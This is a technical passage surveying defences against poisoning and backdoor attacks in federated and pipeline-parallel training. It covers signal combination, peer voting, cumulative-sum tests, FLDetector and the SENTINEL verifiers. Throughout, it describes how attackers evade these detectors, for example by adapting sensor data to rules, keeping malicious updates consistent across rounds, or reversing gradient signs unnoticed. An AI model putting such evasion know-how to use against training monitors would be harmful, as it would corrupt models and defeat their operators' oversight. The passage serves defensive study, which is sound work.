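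The check rejected none of 25 honest data shards, which were separate stretches of normal operation from two physical testbeds and a simulated city network. In the worst shard, 0.51% of rows broke a rule, about half the limit. This is encouraging, but even a check that wrongly rejects 11% of honest shards would reject none in 25 independent trials about 5% of the time. These shards were also not independent, since each group came from a single plant's record. Data from plants with different equipment would be a harder test of the method.

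The check's protection also depends on the sensors. With five rules, the check covered 12 of 35 recorded attacks on SWaT. With nine, it covered 20, which account for 82% of the attack readings. Nijsse and colleagues loosened the criteria for finding rules after the first set missed a ten-hour attack, so the higher figure partly reflects knowledge of the attacks used in the test. On WADI, a water distribution testbed where consumption is unmetered, the program found no usable tank rules and the check covered only 3 of 14 attacks. On a boiler and turbine testbed, the check accepted all data, including false data.

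An attacker who knows the rules can adapt to them. In 20 repetitions with three malicious participants each, the nine-rule check admitted 3 of 60 batches of replayed attack data, but 38 of 60 when the attackers changed the sensor readings just enough to satisfy the rules. These changes also weakened the attack. Averaged over five merging rules, the changes alone removed 55% of the damage, and the check raised this to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). One adapted batch contained a flow of −62 m³ per hour, which a simple limit on plausible readings might have caught. A five-rule check added no significant protection beyond the effect of the changes. Nijsse and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the physical rules and the merging rule together.

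The method assumes that participants train on the data they submit for checking, but a plant can submit honest records and train on false ones. Nijsse and colleagues built a zero-knowledge proof that lets a plant show compliance without revealing its readings, but the proof does not show that the update was computed from those readings. If a plant trains on false records, the coordinator can judge only the update itself.

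### Matching the records

Before combining two sources, a coordinator must check that they refer to the same participant at the same time, and must convert their scores to a common scale.

**Identity.** To combine evidence about a participant, the coordinator needs a table that links the identifiers used by each source. An update arrives under an account name, a network log lists addresses, and a neighbour in a gossip network may know only a cryptographic key. The names can be pseudonyms, but they have to stay the same from round to round. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, state this requirement for FedMAST, a defence that combines several scores and keeps a history for each participant. If a participant can register again under a new name, its history starts afresh.

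**Round number.** Each update belongs to a training round, but logs record clock times. A slow participant may compute its update from the round 40 model and deliver it in round 41, so the coordinator should record which model each update started from. Clocks also disagree, and programs write dates in different formats. In *SECUREVENT*, a design for monitoring message systems, Liang (2026) warns that careless time conversion can create false alarms about repeated messages or hide real delays. He recommends keeping the original timestamp, the converted one and a note of which clock was used.

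**Scale.** Cosines, distances and counts of failed logins have different ranges. Subramanian and colleagues convert each feature x to

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. For the average distances of the five participants in the earlier example (4.16, 3.79, 4.06, 5.24 and 10.21), the formula gives 2.0 for D, the honest participant with unusual data, and 11.0 for E, the attacker. With the mean and standard deviation instead, E would score only 2.0, because its extreme value inflates the standard deviation. For the cosines, the formula gives −1.2 for D and −32.4 for E. A low cosine is suspicious, so the coordinator reverses the sign of the cosine scores before combining them with the distance scores.

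Some reports will be missing because a sensor fails, a neighbour is offline, or a new participant has no history. FedMAST replaces an invalid feature with the round's median, so that it counts neither for nor against the participant, and ignores one of its history scores until at least five participants have appeared often enough. This is fair to newcomers, but an attacker may benefit if it can suppress unfavourable reports. A coordinator should therefore record which participants are missing reports and how often. It also has to decide in advance how to apply a rule that requires two alarms out of three when only two reports arrive, since the error rates change whatever it decides.

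### Rules for combining signals

Suppose a coordinator has three signals with independent errors, each with 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It can flag a participant when at least one signal raises an alarm, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| Two of three | 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8% | 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% |
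| All three | 0.6³ = 21.6% | 0.05³ = 0.01% |

Flagging only when at least two of the three signals are triggered gives slightly higher recall than using any single signal alone, with about one-seventh as many false positives. Flagging when any of the three is triggered suits a lightweight first check that only leads to a closer look. Requiring all three misses almost four in five attackers.

If the third report is missing, flagging on either of the two remaining signals gives 84% recall and a 9.8% false positive rate, while requiring both lowers these to 36% and 0.25%.

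The calculation assumes that every signal has a 60% chance of detecting any kind of attack. This assumption did not hold in the water-plant experiments, where the data check detected only false data and the merging rules had to deal with tampered updates. A coordinator that excluded participants only when a data check and an update check both raised an alarm would have missed nearly every attack. Voting makes sense among sources that can detect the same attack, but sources that cover different attacks should each be able to trigger a response.

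FedMAST uses this kind of vote. The coordinator calculates 22 features of each update, such as its length and the share of the change that falls in the last layer. From these it derives three scores, which measure how extreme the features are compared with the rest of the round, how extreme certain pairs of features are together, and how far the update departs from previously accepted ones. The coordinator marks a participant as suspicious when two of the scores exceed their thresholds. Subramanian and colleagues report that backdoors planted by six kinds of attack worked in 1.51% of attempts on average. Against an attack they designed to evade their own method, the figure was 1.53%, compared with 32.84% for FLAME. These results are for the complete system, which also groups updates, tracks slow changes over time and merges updates more cautiously in suspicious rounds, so they do not show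 how much the vote contributes.

### Bayes' rule and correlated signals

Counting votes treats all signals as equal. Bayes' rule weighs each one by how well it separates attackers from honest participants, and it takes into account how common attackers are. It is easiest to use with odds, i.e. the probability that a participant is malicious divided by the probability that it is honest:

odds after an alarm = odds before × recall / false positive rate

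A signal that stays silent lowers the odds, which the coordinator then multiplies by (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate).

If 1% of participants are malicious, the odds that any given participant is malicious start at 1 to 99. An alarm from a detector with 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate multiplies the odds by 12, to 12 to 99, which is a probability of about 11%. Three independent alarms multiply the odds by 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 and raise the probability to about 95%. A missing alarm multiplies the odds by 0.42, so two alarms out of three give a probability of about 38%. A two-of-three vote would flag the participant in either case, although the evidence is much weaker with two alarms than with three.

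If the three signals are copies of one another, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 11%. Real signals are usually partly correlated. Suppose the second signal also flags half of the honest participants that the first wrongly flags, instead of the 5% expected under independence, while its recall remains 60%. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 instead of 12, and the probability rises only to about 13%.

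False alarms tend to coincide because they have common causes. An honest participant with unusual data will send an update with an unusual length, direction and distance, so scores based on these three measures will all flag it. The three scores in FedMAST come from the same 22 features of the same update, so they may be strongly correlated. The metrics that Dolatabadi and colleagues combine in their pipeline detector may be correlated too. A data check, an update score and a hardware log have less in common, though an unusual participant can still stand out in more than one of them.

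An operator can use rounds known to be honest to measure how often two signals falsely flag the same participant. If each signal flags 5% of honest participants and the two are independent, both will flag the same participant about 0.25% of the time. If the measured rate is 2.5%, the operator should use that as the false-alarm rate for a double alarm when applying Bayes' rule, or treat the two signals as one. This measurement needs a lot of data, because 1,000 honest submissions would produce only two or three double alarms if the signals were independent. Two signals may also miss the same attackers, which the operator can measure only by running simulated attacks, since honest rounds contain no attacks.

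### Verdicts from other participants

Participants hold data that the coordinator lacks, so they can test a model on cases that the coordinator could not. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind. After each round, a new random group of participants tests the merged model on their own data. Each participant compares the model's errors in every class with those of recent models and votes to reject the new model if the errors have changed more than expected. If enough participants vote to reject it, the coordinator keeps the old model.

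Andreina and colleagues report a detection accuracy of up to 100% with a false positive rate below 5% on two image datasets, even though none of the voters had data containing the backdoor. The voters could still detect it because planting a backdoor tends to change the model's errors in one or a few ordinary classes. Because the voters see only the merged model, the method works with secure aggregation but cannot identify who planted the backdoor.

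Malicious voters may approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one to delay training. Suppose ten voters each detect a backdoor with 60% probability and wrongly object to a clean model with 5% probability, and four objections are enough to reject. If all ten are honest and their errors are independent, they reject 94.5% of poisoned models and 0.1% of clean ones. If three of them always vote the wrong way, the group rejects only 71% of poisoned models and 30% of clean ones. Requiring five objections reduces the false rejections to 4.4%, but then the group catches only 42% of poisoned models. An honest majority therefore works only if the honest voters are also accurate and the threshold is higher than the number of malicious voters.

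*CrowdGuard* (2022) applies voting to individual models to identify suspicious participants. The coordinator sends each participant's model to the others, who examine how the outputs of its hidden layers change on their own data and then vote. Because a model can reveal information about the data it was trained on, this examination takes place inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. A malicious voter can still feed false data into the enclave, so *CrowdGuard* includes a step to limit the effect of manipulated votes.

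Without a coordinator, participants have to ask one another. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, designed ARGUS for networks in which participants exchange models with their neighbours. It proceeds in three steps:

1. A participant searches each model it receives for a small pattern that, when added to pictures, makes the model assign them to one particular class. If it finds a pattern that works often enough, it treats the model as suspicious.
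2. It asks the sender's other neighbours, who received the same model, whether they found a pattern too.
3. It rejects the model only if enough of them (at least κ) found a similar one.

When a model contains a real backdoor, different participants tend to find roughly the same pattern because they are all recovering the same trigger. The patterns they find in a clean model that raises suspicion depend on each participant's own data and look like unrelated noise. Agreement between participants is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, whereas agreement between scores of the same update may only reflect a shared error.

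The main experiments used a network of 16 participants, two of them malicious, with three neighbours each. On a set of small photographs with very uneven data, participants who acted on their own suspicions rejected 82% of all updates. This stopped the backdoor almost completely, but the models were 13 percentage points less accurate than with an ideal defence that knows who the attackers are. With confirmation by neighbours, the rejection rate fell to 14%, the same as for the ideal defence. The backdoor worked in 6.9% of attempts, compared with 78.0% without a defence, and accuracy was 45.6%, less than three points below the ideal defence. Multi-Krum did worse on both measures, with the backdoor working in 17.8% of attempts and accuracy at 41.5%.

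Biswas and colleagues report that, on the same photographs, participants rejected 1.1% of honest updates and accepted 20.0% of malicious ones. Because some malicious updates get through, participants also keep a record of each neighbour and permanently exclude those whose updates they repeatedly reject.

The method requires every participant to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours. A participant with three neighbours can therefore have one hostile neighbour if κ = 1, but none if κ = 2. A low κ makes it harder for attackers to shield an accomplice by denying that they found anything, but easier to frame an honest participant by confirming a false alarm. In the experiments, attackers tried to frame others by sending random patterns, which rarely match. An attacker who could guess what a false pattern looks like would be more dangerous. ARGUS looks only for small visual patterns, so it does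 not cover backdoors triggered by the content of a picture, such as a car of a certain colour.

### Training several models side by side

A coordinator can create a second source of evidence by training more than one model. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) proposes training several small language models at once, each with a different random group of participants. The coordinator compares the models' parameters and their losses on a shared set of test prompts. If one model diverges from the others, its group probably included an attacker, so the coordinator looks for participants who contributed to the diverging models.

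This approach does not need a long history for each participant, which is useful when phones connect only occasionally. If each participant takes part in a round with 20% probability, about 63% of them will have appeared fewer than five times after 20 rounds, too few for a detector that requires five observations per participant.

Behfar and Mortier derive how far apart two models should be after one round. If both start from the same parameters, their expected squared distance is

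(2η² / n) · (p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·Vₘ + (1 − p)·Vₕ)

Here η is the step size, n the number of participants per model, p the share of malicious participants and b the shift they add to their updates. Vₘ and Vₕ are the variances of malicious and honest updates, summed over all parameters. Suppose both variances are 1 and 5% of participants are malicious. A shift of length 3 then raises the expected squared distance by 43%, but a shift of 0.5 raises it by only about 1%, which normal variation would hide. If the attackers all send the same update, Vₘ is zero, and a shift below about 1.03 leaves the two models closer together on average than they would be without an attack.

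The experimental results are consistent with this calculation, at least for small shifts. Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 participants over 20 rounds and measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores an attacked case higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With three models, the AUC for backdoors was roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how many participants were available. Two simpler detectors, one that tracks updates over time and one that looks for unusually long updates, mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.7. When attackers shifted the model slowly over many rounds, the multi-model method ranked clean cases above attacked ones more often than not, with an AUC of only 0.3 to 0.45.

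The evidence for this method is still thin. The training data came from a small pool of sentence openings such as "Once upon a time", and the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Using more models did not consistently help. In a test with 5% attackers and 20% participation, the distance between models during a backdoor attack was larger with two models than with three, and the system isolated no one in either setting. Behfar and Mortier also report a lower running time for several models than for a single undefended one, which is hard to explain because each additional model needs its own training. Comparing models may be useful as an extra alarm for abrupt attacks, but there is little reason yet to rely on it alone.

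### Logs and evidence from other organisations

Research on combining machine and network logs with scores from model training is scarce, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary computer security. Liang compared fixed rules, an anomaly detector and a combination of the two on 3,600 five-second periods of simulated message traffic. The fixed rules, which covered known violations such as too many failed logins, raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the attack periods. The anomaly detector found all of them but wrongly flagged 1.21% of normal periods. The combination found 97.3% with no false alarms. Liang presents this as an illustration, not a benchmark, because he generated both the traffic and the attacks. It still suggests that a coordinator should keep simple rules for things that must never happen, such as two updates from one account in the same round, alongside scores for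 behaviour that is merely unusual.

Logs are most useful when several organisations compare them, because an intruder may move from one network to another. They are also sensitive, since they show who communicates with whom. *ENTENTE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's data protection regulation covers transfers within a company as well as between companies, and that Singapore's law restricts using personal data for a new purpose without consent. Organisations therefore need a legal basis before they pool logs, even for security.

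Xu and colleagues propose training a shared intrusion detector by federated learning, which leaves the raw logs where they are. The organisations must collect the same kind of logs, use the same type of detector and agree on an outside party, such as a parent company, to merge the updates. That party learns the total number of machines but not necessarily how many each organisation has. The approach assumes that network equipment records traffic correctly even when an intruder controls some of the machines. It also creates another shared model that a participant can poison. Xu and colleagues limit the length of updates to reduce this risk, and fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded in one of their test settings.

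Organisations that only want to warn each other about a participant can share much less. To apply Bayes' rule, the recipient needs the participant's shared pseudonym, the round, the verdict, and the detector's recall and false positive rate. The recipient also needs to know what evidence the verdict came from. If two organisations flag the same participant because of the same blocklist, their alarms should count as one.

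## Catching tampering early in a training run

Most of the scores described so far use data from only one round, so an attacker can stay below the threshold in every round and still do damage. Suppose tampering moves one parameter of the merged model by 0.01 per round, while honest updates vary by 0.1. No round looks suspicious, but after 200 rounds the parameter is off by 2 unless honest updates pull it back.

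A late alarm also wastes more training. *FedRecover* (2022) notes that after the coordinator finds the malicious participants, it still has to obtain an accurate model from the poisoned one. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) warns that recovery will fail if the honest participants just continue from the compromised model, and describes retraining without the attackers as the ideal. If tampering begins in round 50, going back to a clean copy discards 250 rounds of training when the alarm comes in round 300, but only ten when it comes in round 60.

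### Adding up small deviations

A lasting shift in a participant's suspicion scores becomes easier to detect over time because, as the scores are added up, the shift grows faster than the noise. Suppose the scores are scaled so that honest ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tampering raises the average to 1. A typical tampered score does not stand out, since about 16% of honest scores are higher. Over 25 rounds, however, the tampered scores add up to about 25, while the sum of 25 honest scores has a standard deviation of only 5.

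One way to use this is an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average:

m_t = β · m_(t−1) + (1 − β) · z_t

With β = 0.9, the latest score counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and so on. The standard deviation of the average is √((1 − β) / (1 + β)), or about 0.23, so an alarm at three standard deviations goes off at 0.69. After a shift of 1, the average should pass that level in about 12 rounds. A larger β smooths out more noise but makes the alarm slower to react.

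The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect, pulls S_t back towards zero as long as the participant is honest. S_t can't fall below zero, so a participant can't use earlier good behaviour to offset a later attack. In the following example, k is 0.5, h is 5 and tampering starts in round 3.

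| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score z | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Total S | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes in round 9, although no score is above 2.1. A three-sigma rule, which flags any score above 3, would have flagged none of these scores.

### Delay against false alarms

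Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of rounds until a cumulative-sum alarm. With Δ for the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166, it is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

or b² if Δ is zero. The table compares the test, again with k = 0.5 and h = 5, with the three-sigma rule.

| Shift in the average score | Cumulative sum | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 940 rounds | 740 rounds |
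| 0.5 | 38 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The cumulative sum catches a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast and raises slightly fewer false alarms. Its speed advantage disappears for large shifts, so it makes sense to run both rules.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but modestly increases the detection delay. At h = 6, false alarms occur about every 2,570 rounds and the delay for a shift of 1 is 12 rounds. At h = 8, the figures are about 19,100 and 16 rounds. The operator will need to raise h somewhat, because a false alarm every 940 rounds per participant means one every nine or ten rounds among 100 honest participants.

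These figures assume that the scores are independent from round to round and follow a bell curve, and that only high scores count as suspicious. All three assumptions can fail in training:

- With uneven data, an honest participant may always score a little high. If its average is 0.5 instead of 0, the test will falsely flag it about every 38 rounds. Scaling its scores by its own history solves this, but lets an attacker who is present from the start define its own normal range.
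- Scores that drift slowly produce long runs of high values by chance, and therefore more false alarms.
- A one-sided test misses tampering that lowers the score, for example by copying the average update. A second total for low scores would catch it, but would also halve the time between false alarms to about 470 rounds.

The counts are also limited to rounds in which the participant takes part. If the coordinator picks a tenth of the participants each round, a participant takes about 100 rounds to make ten submissions.

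*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) runs a cumulative-sum test on each participant in federated learning, using ranks to avoid assuming a bell curve. In each round, it ranks the participants by how far their updates lie from the main pattern of variation. The ranks of honest participants follow a known distribution however the distances are distributed, so the operator can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. The proof requires all participants to draw their data independently from the same population, so it doesn't apply when data are uneven across participants.

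Detection takes longer when the evidence comes from several sources and some of them send false reports. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) considers sensors that report to a central point. If no sensor is compromised, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In the example above, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five rounds. A simple attack using a single compromised sensor makes the delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, so making them ten times rarer would make the delay about ten times as long. The proposed remedy is to give each sensor its own test, ignore the first alarm and act on the second.

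If up to M sensors may send false data, the equivalent rule is to wait for M + 1 alarms. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) compares this rule with one that adds up only the lowest totals, so that a few inflated ones cannot cause an alarm. When false alarms must be very rare, the low-sum rule detects the change faster by a factor equal to the number of affected sensors minus M. If the change affects ten sensors and M is 2, the low-sum rule is about eight times as fast.

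Restoring a clean model also requires knowing when the tampering began. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) includes a simulation in which five of ten participants shift their parameters halfway through a 500-step run. The test detected a shift of 0.5 in 17% of runs and a shift of 1 in 97%, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. The alarm came about 160 steps after the tampering began for a shift of 1, and about 85 steps after for a shift of 3. For shifts of 1 or more, the estimated starting point was close to the true value of 250 on average, but for a shift of 1 the 95% range ran from step 144 to step 309. The copy saved at the estimated start may therefore already be corrupted, so restoring an earlier one is safer.

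### Comparing a participant with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) looks for a different kind of pattern over time. An honest participant trains on the same data in every round, so its gradient should change only because the shared model has changed. The coordinator can predict that change:

predicted gradient = previous gradient + H · (current model − previous model)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient responds to small changes in the parameters. For a model with a million parameters, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so the detector uses L-BFGS, which estimates the matrix's effect from recent changes in the parameters and gradient.

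Suppose a model has one parameter, which has just risen from 1.0 to 1.1, and H is 2. A participant whose last gradient was 0.50 should now send about 0.70. The error is 0.02 if it sends 0.68 and 1.10 if it sends −0.40. A participant's suspicion score is its average error over recent rounds. *FedSECA* (2024), which used the method as a comparison, averaged over ten rounds. The coordinator then applies the gap statistic, a test for the number of groups in a dataset, to the scores. If there is more than one group, the coordinator splits the participants into two and keeps the group with the lower scores.

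This approach is fairer to someone with unusual data, such as the phone user who writes in Finnish, because that person's updates differ from everyone else's but are consistent with that person's earlier updates. However, Dou and colleagues place FLDetector among the detection methods that often flag honest participants in complex settings, especially when sabotage and targeted attacks occur together. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) showed that attackers can evade FLDetector by keeping their malicious updates consistent from one round to the next. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* still uses the underlying check, estimating a separate H for each participant and scoring the errors over a sliding window.

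How far back a detector should look depends on the attack. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) uses a short and a long history of each participant's gradients. The short history identifies participants who send noise, whether through malice or unreliable equipment. After removing the untargeted attackers, the coordinator divides the long histories into two groups and treats the smaller one as targeted attackers, whose small but consistent bias only stands out over many rounds. This division produces a smaller group even when no one is attacking, so the coordinator needs a separate check that targeted attackers are present, such as the gap statistic in FLDetector.

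#### Watching the loss: FL-LTD

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, do without gradients altogether. In their method, FL-LTD, each participant reports its training loss ℓ along with its update, and the coordinator calculates the relative change since the last round:

Δ_t = |ℓ_t − ℓ_(t−1)| / (ℓ_(t−1) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 gives a change of 0.1, and a jump from 0.45 to 1.80 gives a change of 3. The coordinator flags a participant if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a participant if the change stays below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may indicate a free-rider. It then reduces the flagged participant's weight for a fixed number of rounds, and each new anomaly restarts the count.

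The method keeps a record of past alarms but does not add up small deviations as a cumulative sum does, so a gradual change can stay between the thresholds. Reducing an attacker's weight also offers limited protection. In the earlier example with updates of +0.10, +0.12 and −5.00, giving the attacker a weight of 0.2 would change the merged update from −1.59 to −0.35, which is still in the wrong direction.

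Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on handwritten digits with five participants, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. The final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. They give no precision, recall or accuracy for a run without an attack. They describe the attack as falsifying the reported loss, but plain averaging does not use that report, so a false report alone could not have lowered its accuracy to 41%. Something else must have harmed the model, and the improvement is hard to interpret without knowing what it was. The greater weakness is that the coordinator accepts each participant's reported loss without checking it, so an attacker can send a corrupted update with a plausible loss.

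### SENTINEL: moving averages in a pipeline

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at the company Pluralis Research, applies moving averages to pipeline-parallel training. Here the average does not smooth a participant's score but serves as the reference. The system works as follows:

1. All activations and gradients pass through verifier nodes, trusted machines placed between the stages. These need no graphics processor. At the cloud prices in the paper, one costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a participant's machine.
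2. For the first 1,000 steps, only honest participants take part. The verifiers compute a moving average of the activations at each stage, with β = 0.9, and of the gradients, with β = 0.8. They also record how far individual submissions normally lie from these averages.
3. After this warm-up, the verifier measures four distances between each submission and the average: the mean absolute difference; the Euclidean distance after scaling both to the same mean and spread; the share of entries with the opposite sign; and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the two distributions of values along random directions.
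4. It flags the submission if any of the four distances lies outside its limits, and leaves flagged submissions out of the average.
5. A flag counts as one strike, and five strikes lead to a permanent ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the verifier removes a strike. A deviation about 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban.

The limits, or fences, are the median of recent accepted distances plus or minus a multiple of the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If the median is 0.40 and the middle half runs from 0.38 to 0.42, a multiple of 1.5 gives limits of 0.34 and 0.46. The verifier continually adjusts the multiple to keep a chosen share of accepted distances outside the limits. In the main experiments, this target was 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients. Eight participants and a history of 100 steps give only 800 distances, so a single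 outlier is 0.125% of them, more than either target. In effect, the verifier widens the limits until no recent distance lies outside them or it has made ten adjustments.

To avoid blaming honest participants further down the pipeline, the verifier marks a flagged batch as tainted, and later verifiers ignore the anomalies it causes. During the backward pass, they replace the affected gradients with the moving average. This contains the damage before the attacker is banned, without alerting the attacker. If more than half of the participants at a stage are flagged at once, the verifier treats the anomalies as a natural change in the data or model and drops the flags.

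#### Detection results

The main experiments ran for 5,000 steps with 128 participants and a model of 0.6 billion parameters. On C4, a large collection of web text, SENTINEL caught every attacker in 11 of the 12 activation attacks and 92% of attackers in the other. In nine of the 12, it banned attackers after an average of about six steps, which is close to the minimum because a ban requires five strikes.

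In a harder test, each attacker used a randomly assigned method, and three of the eight participants at each checked stage were malicious. Across three datasets, precision was 82% to 92% and recall 87% to 92%, and detection took 53 to 78 steps on average. These percentages correspond to catching 34 to 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagging three to eight of the 65 honest participants at the checked stages, so 5% to 12% of those honest participants were removed. The model's loss was still within about 0.01 of that in a run without attacks.

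Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested how much the moving average contributes. With it, precision was 100% and the loss was 3.83. When they replaced it with the plain average of a single step, precision was 23% and the loss was 6.25. Recall was still 100%, but a detector can achieve that by flagging nearly every participant. They describe the attack in this test as replaying activations from 100 steps earlier, for which their main results give a precision of 89%. The 100% precision and 3.83 loss instead match their main results for replayed gradients, so the two sides of the comparison may not involve the same attack, though the improvement is large in either case.

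Combining all four distances also improved detection of mixed attacks, raising precision from 71% to 84% and recall from 89% to 92% compared with the mean absolute difference alone. Precision rose even though flagging on any one of several signals normally increases false alarms. This is probably because an attacker missed by a single distance goes on to corrupt the average and the later stages, which makes honest participants look suspicious.

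Most of these tests limited how many attackers acted at once, usually to a quarter of them. Detection worked until about 60% of them acted together, after which false positives increased sharply. In a separate test, attackers who knew the method kept their own moving average and sent values that drifted from it towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them without flagging anyone else. However, that attack was not subtle, since it raised the loss to 7.8 when there was no defence. A more demanding test would use attackers who tune their changes to stay just inside the fences, or who slowly corrupt the reference.

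The settings did not always carry over to other models. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 64 participants, the detector had 100% recall on replayed activations but only 37.5% precision. Flagging everyone at each checked stage would have given the same result, since 37.5% of the participants there were malicious. The detector caught none of the attackers who added random noise. In the live 2,500-step run on 128 rented machines, precision was 100%, but recall was 75% for gradient attacks and 67% for a mixture of both kinds of attack.

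### Do missed attacks matter?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses do negligible harm. Several gradient attacks on C4 put this to the test.

| Gradient attack | Recall | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| All signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| 10% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
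| 30% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| Subtle noise, three strengths | 75% to 79% | 3.94 to 3.97 | 4.17 to 4.22 |

None of the missed attacks stopped the training, and the damage is small beside a loss of 8 or 11. But it is not negligible. The increase of 0.07 to 0.17 is far larger than the variation of less than 0.01 that the researchers found when they repeated two other experiments with different random seeds. Doubling the model to 1.2 billion parameters, with slightly smaller batches, lowered the loss by only about 0.10. An undetected attacker could thus cancel out the benefit of a model twice the size. (It is odd that reversing more signs did less damage.)

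The detector probably missed these attacks because gradients from different batches have little in common. If about half of an honest gradient's signs already differ from the average, reversing some or all of them hardly changes how many differ, and it doesn't change the gradient's length.

The claim also rests on a theorem that if attackers stay below a fixed threshold τ, training still gets within a certain distance of a solution, and that this distance shrinks with τ. The proof shows that a change smaller than a certain size will not raise the score above τ, then treats this size as the largest change that can escape detection. This does not follow, because a larger change may also leave the score low, as the reversed signs did. Even if the step were valid, the limit could be loose, because it contains the product of the factors by which each later stage can amplify an error. If 15 stages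 each amplify an error by 1.5, the product is 438.

### What SENTINEL takes on trust

The verifiers have to be honest, since they see all the traffic and decide on the bans. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's operator to run them, and leave verification by volunteers to future work. They also assume that honest participants hold the first layer and the last two. An attacker at the first layer could corrupt the input, and one at the end could falsify the labels or the loss, without tampering with the traffic in between. In the main experiments, this assumption covered three of the 16 stages, or 24 of the 128 participants.

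The honest warm-up requires the operator to own at least one complete pipeline. In the paper's example of a 40-layer model, the operator starts with 40 machines and later admits 280 volunteers, so it controls 12.5% of the final network. The warm-up is hard to shorten because early training is volatile, which makes the fences unreliable. When verification began earlier, it still caught most attackers but also flagged many honest participants. Precision settled only after about 1,000 steps, a fifth of the length of the main training runs. Until then, the operator's only protection is its control over who takes part.

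## Setting the alarm threshold and limiting false positives

Every detector needs a threshold, the score at which the coordinator starts treating a participant as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest participants.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious and that a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. On average it flags 9.5 attackers and 19.8 of the 990 honest participants, so its precision is 9.5 / 29.3, or 32%. About two in three accusations are false, although both error rates look low. With π for the share of participants who are malicious, the general formula is

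precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

The false positive rate affects precision far more than recall does here. Catching every attacker would raise precision only to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 49%. To reach 90% precision, the detector could flag only about one in 1,000 honest participants.

People often judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this to computer security. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about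 2% are. Axelsson infers from studies of control rooms in power stations and factories that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, though he found no such experiments in computer security.

Distributed training networks can reach similar ratios. If one participant in 1,000 is malicious and tampers in 1% of rounds, only one submission in 100,000 is bad.

### Repeated tests

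A detector that scores every submission has many chances to flag each honest participant by mistake. With a 1% false positive rate per round and independent errors, an honest participant has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one flag in 100 rounds. If the coordinator bans participants only after five flags, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to 0.3%, or about three of the 990 honest participants.

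This protection weakens in a longer run. Over 1,000 rounds, an honest participant collects ten flags on average, and the five-flag rule bans 97% of honest participants. The coordinator therefore has to let flags expire, as SENTINEL does with strikes, or count only flags from recent rounds.

The calculation also assumes that every honest participant has the same 1% false-positive rate. If one of them has unusual data that raises its rate to 5%, the rule has a 56% chance of banning it within 100 rounds. More flags add little evidence that this participant is malicious, because they all have the same harmless cause.

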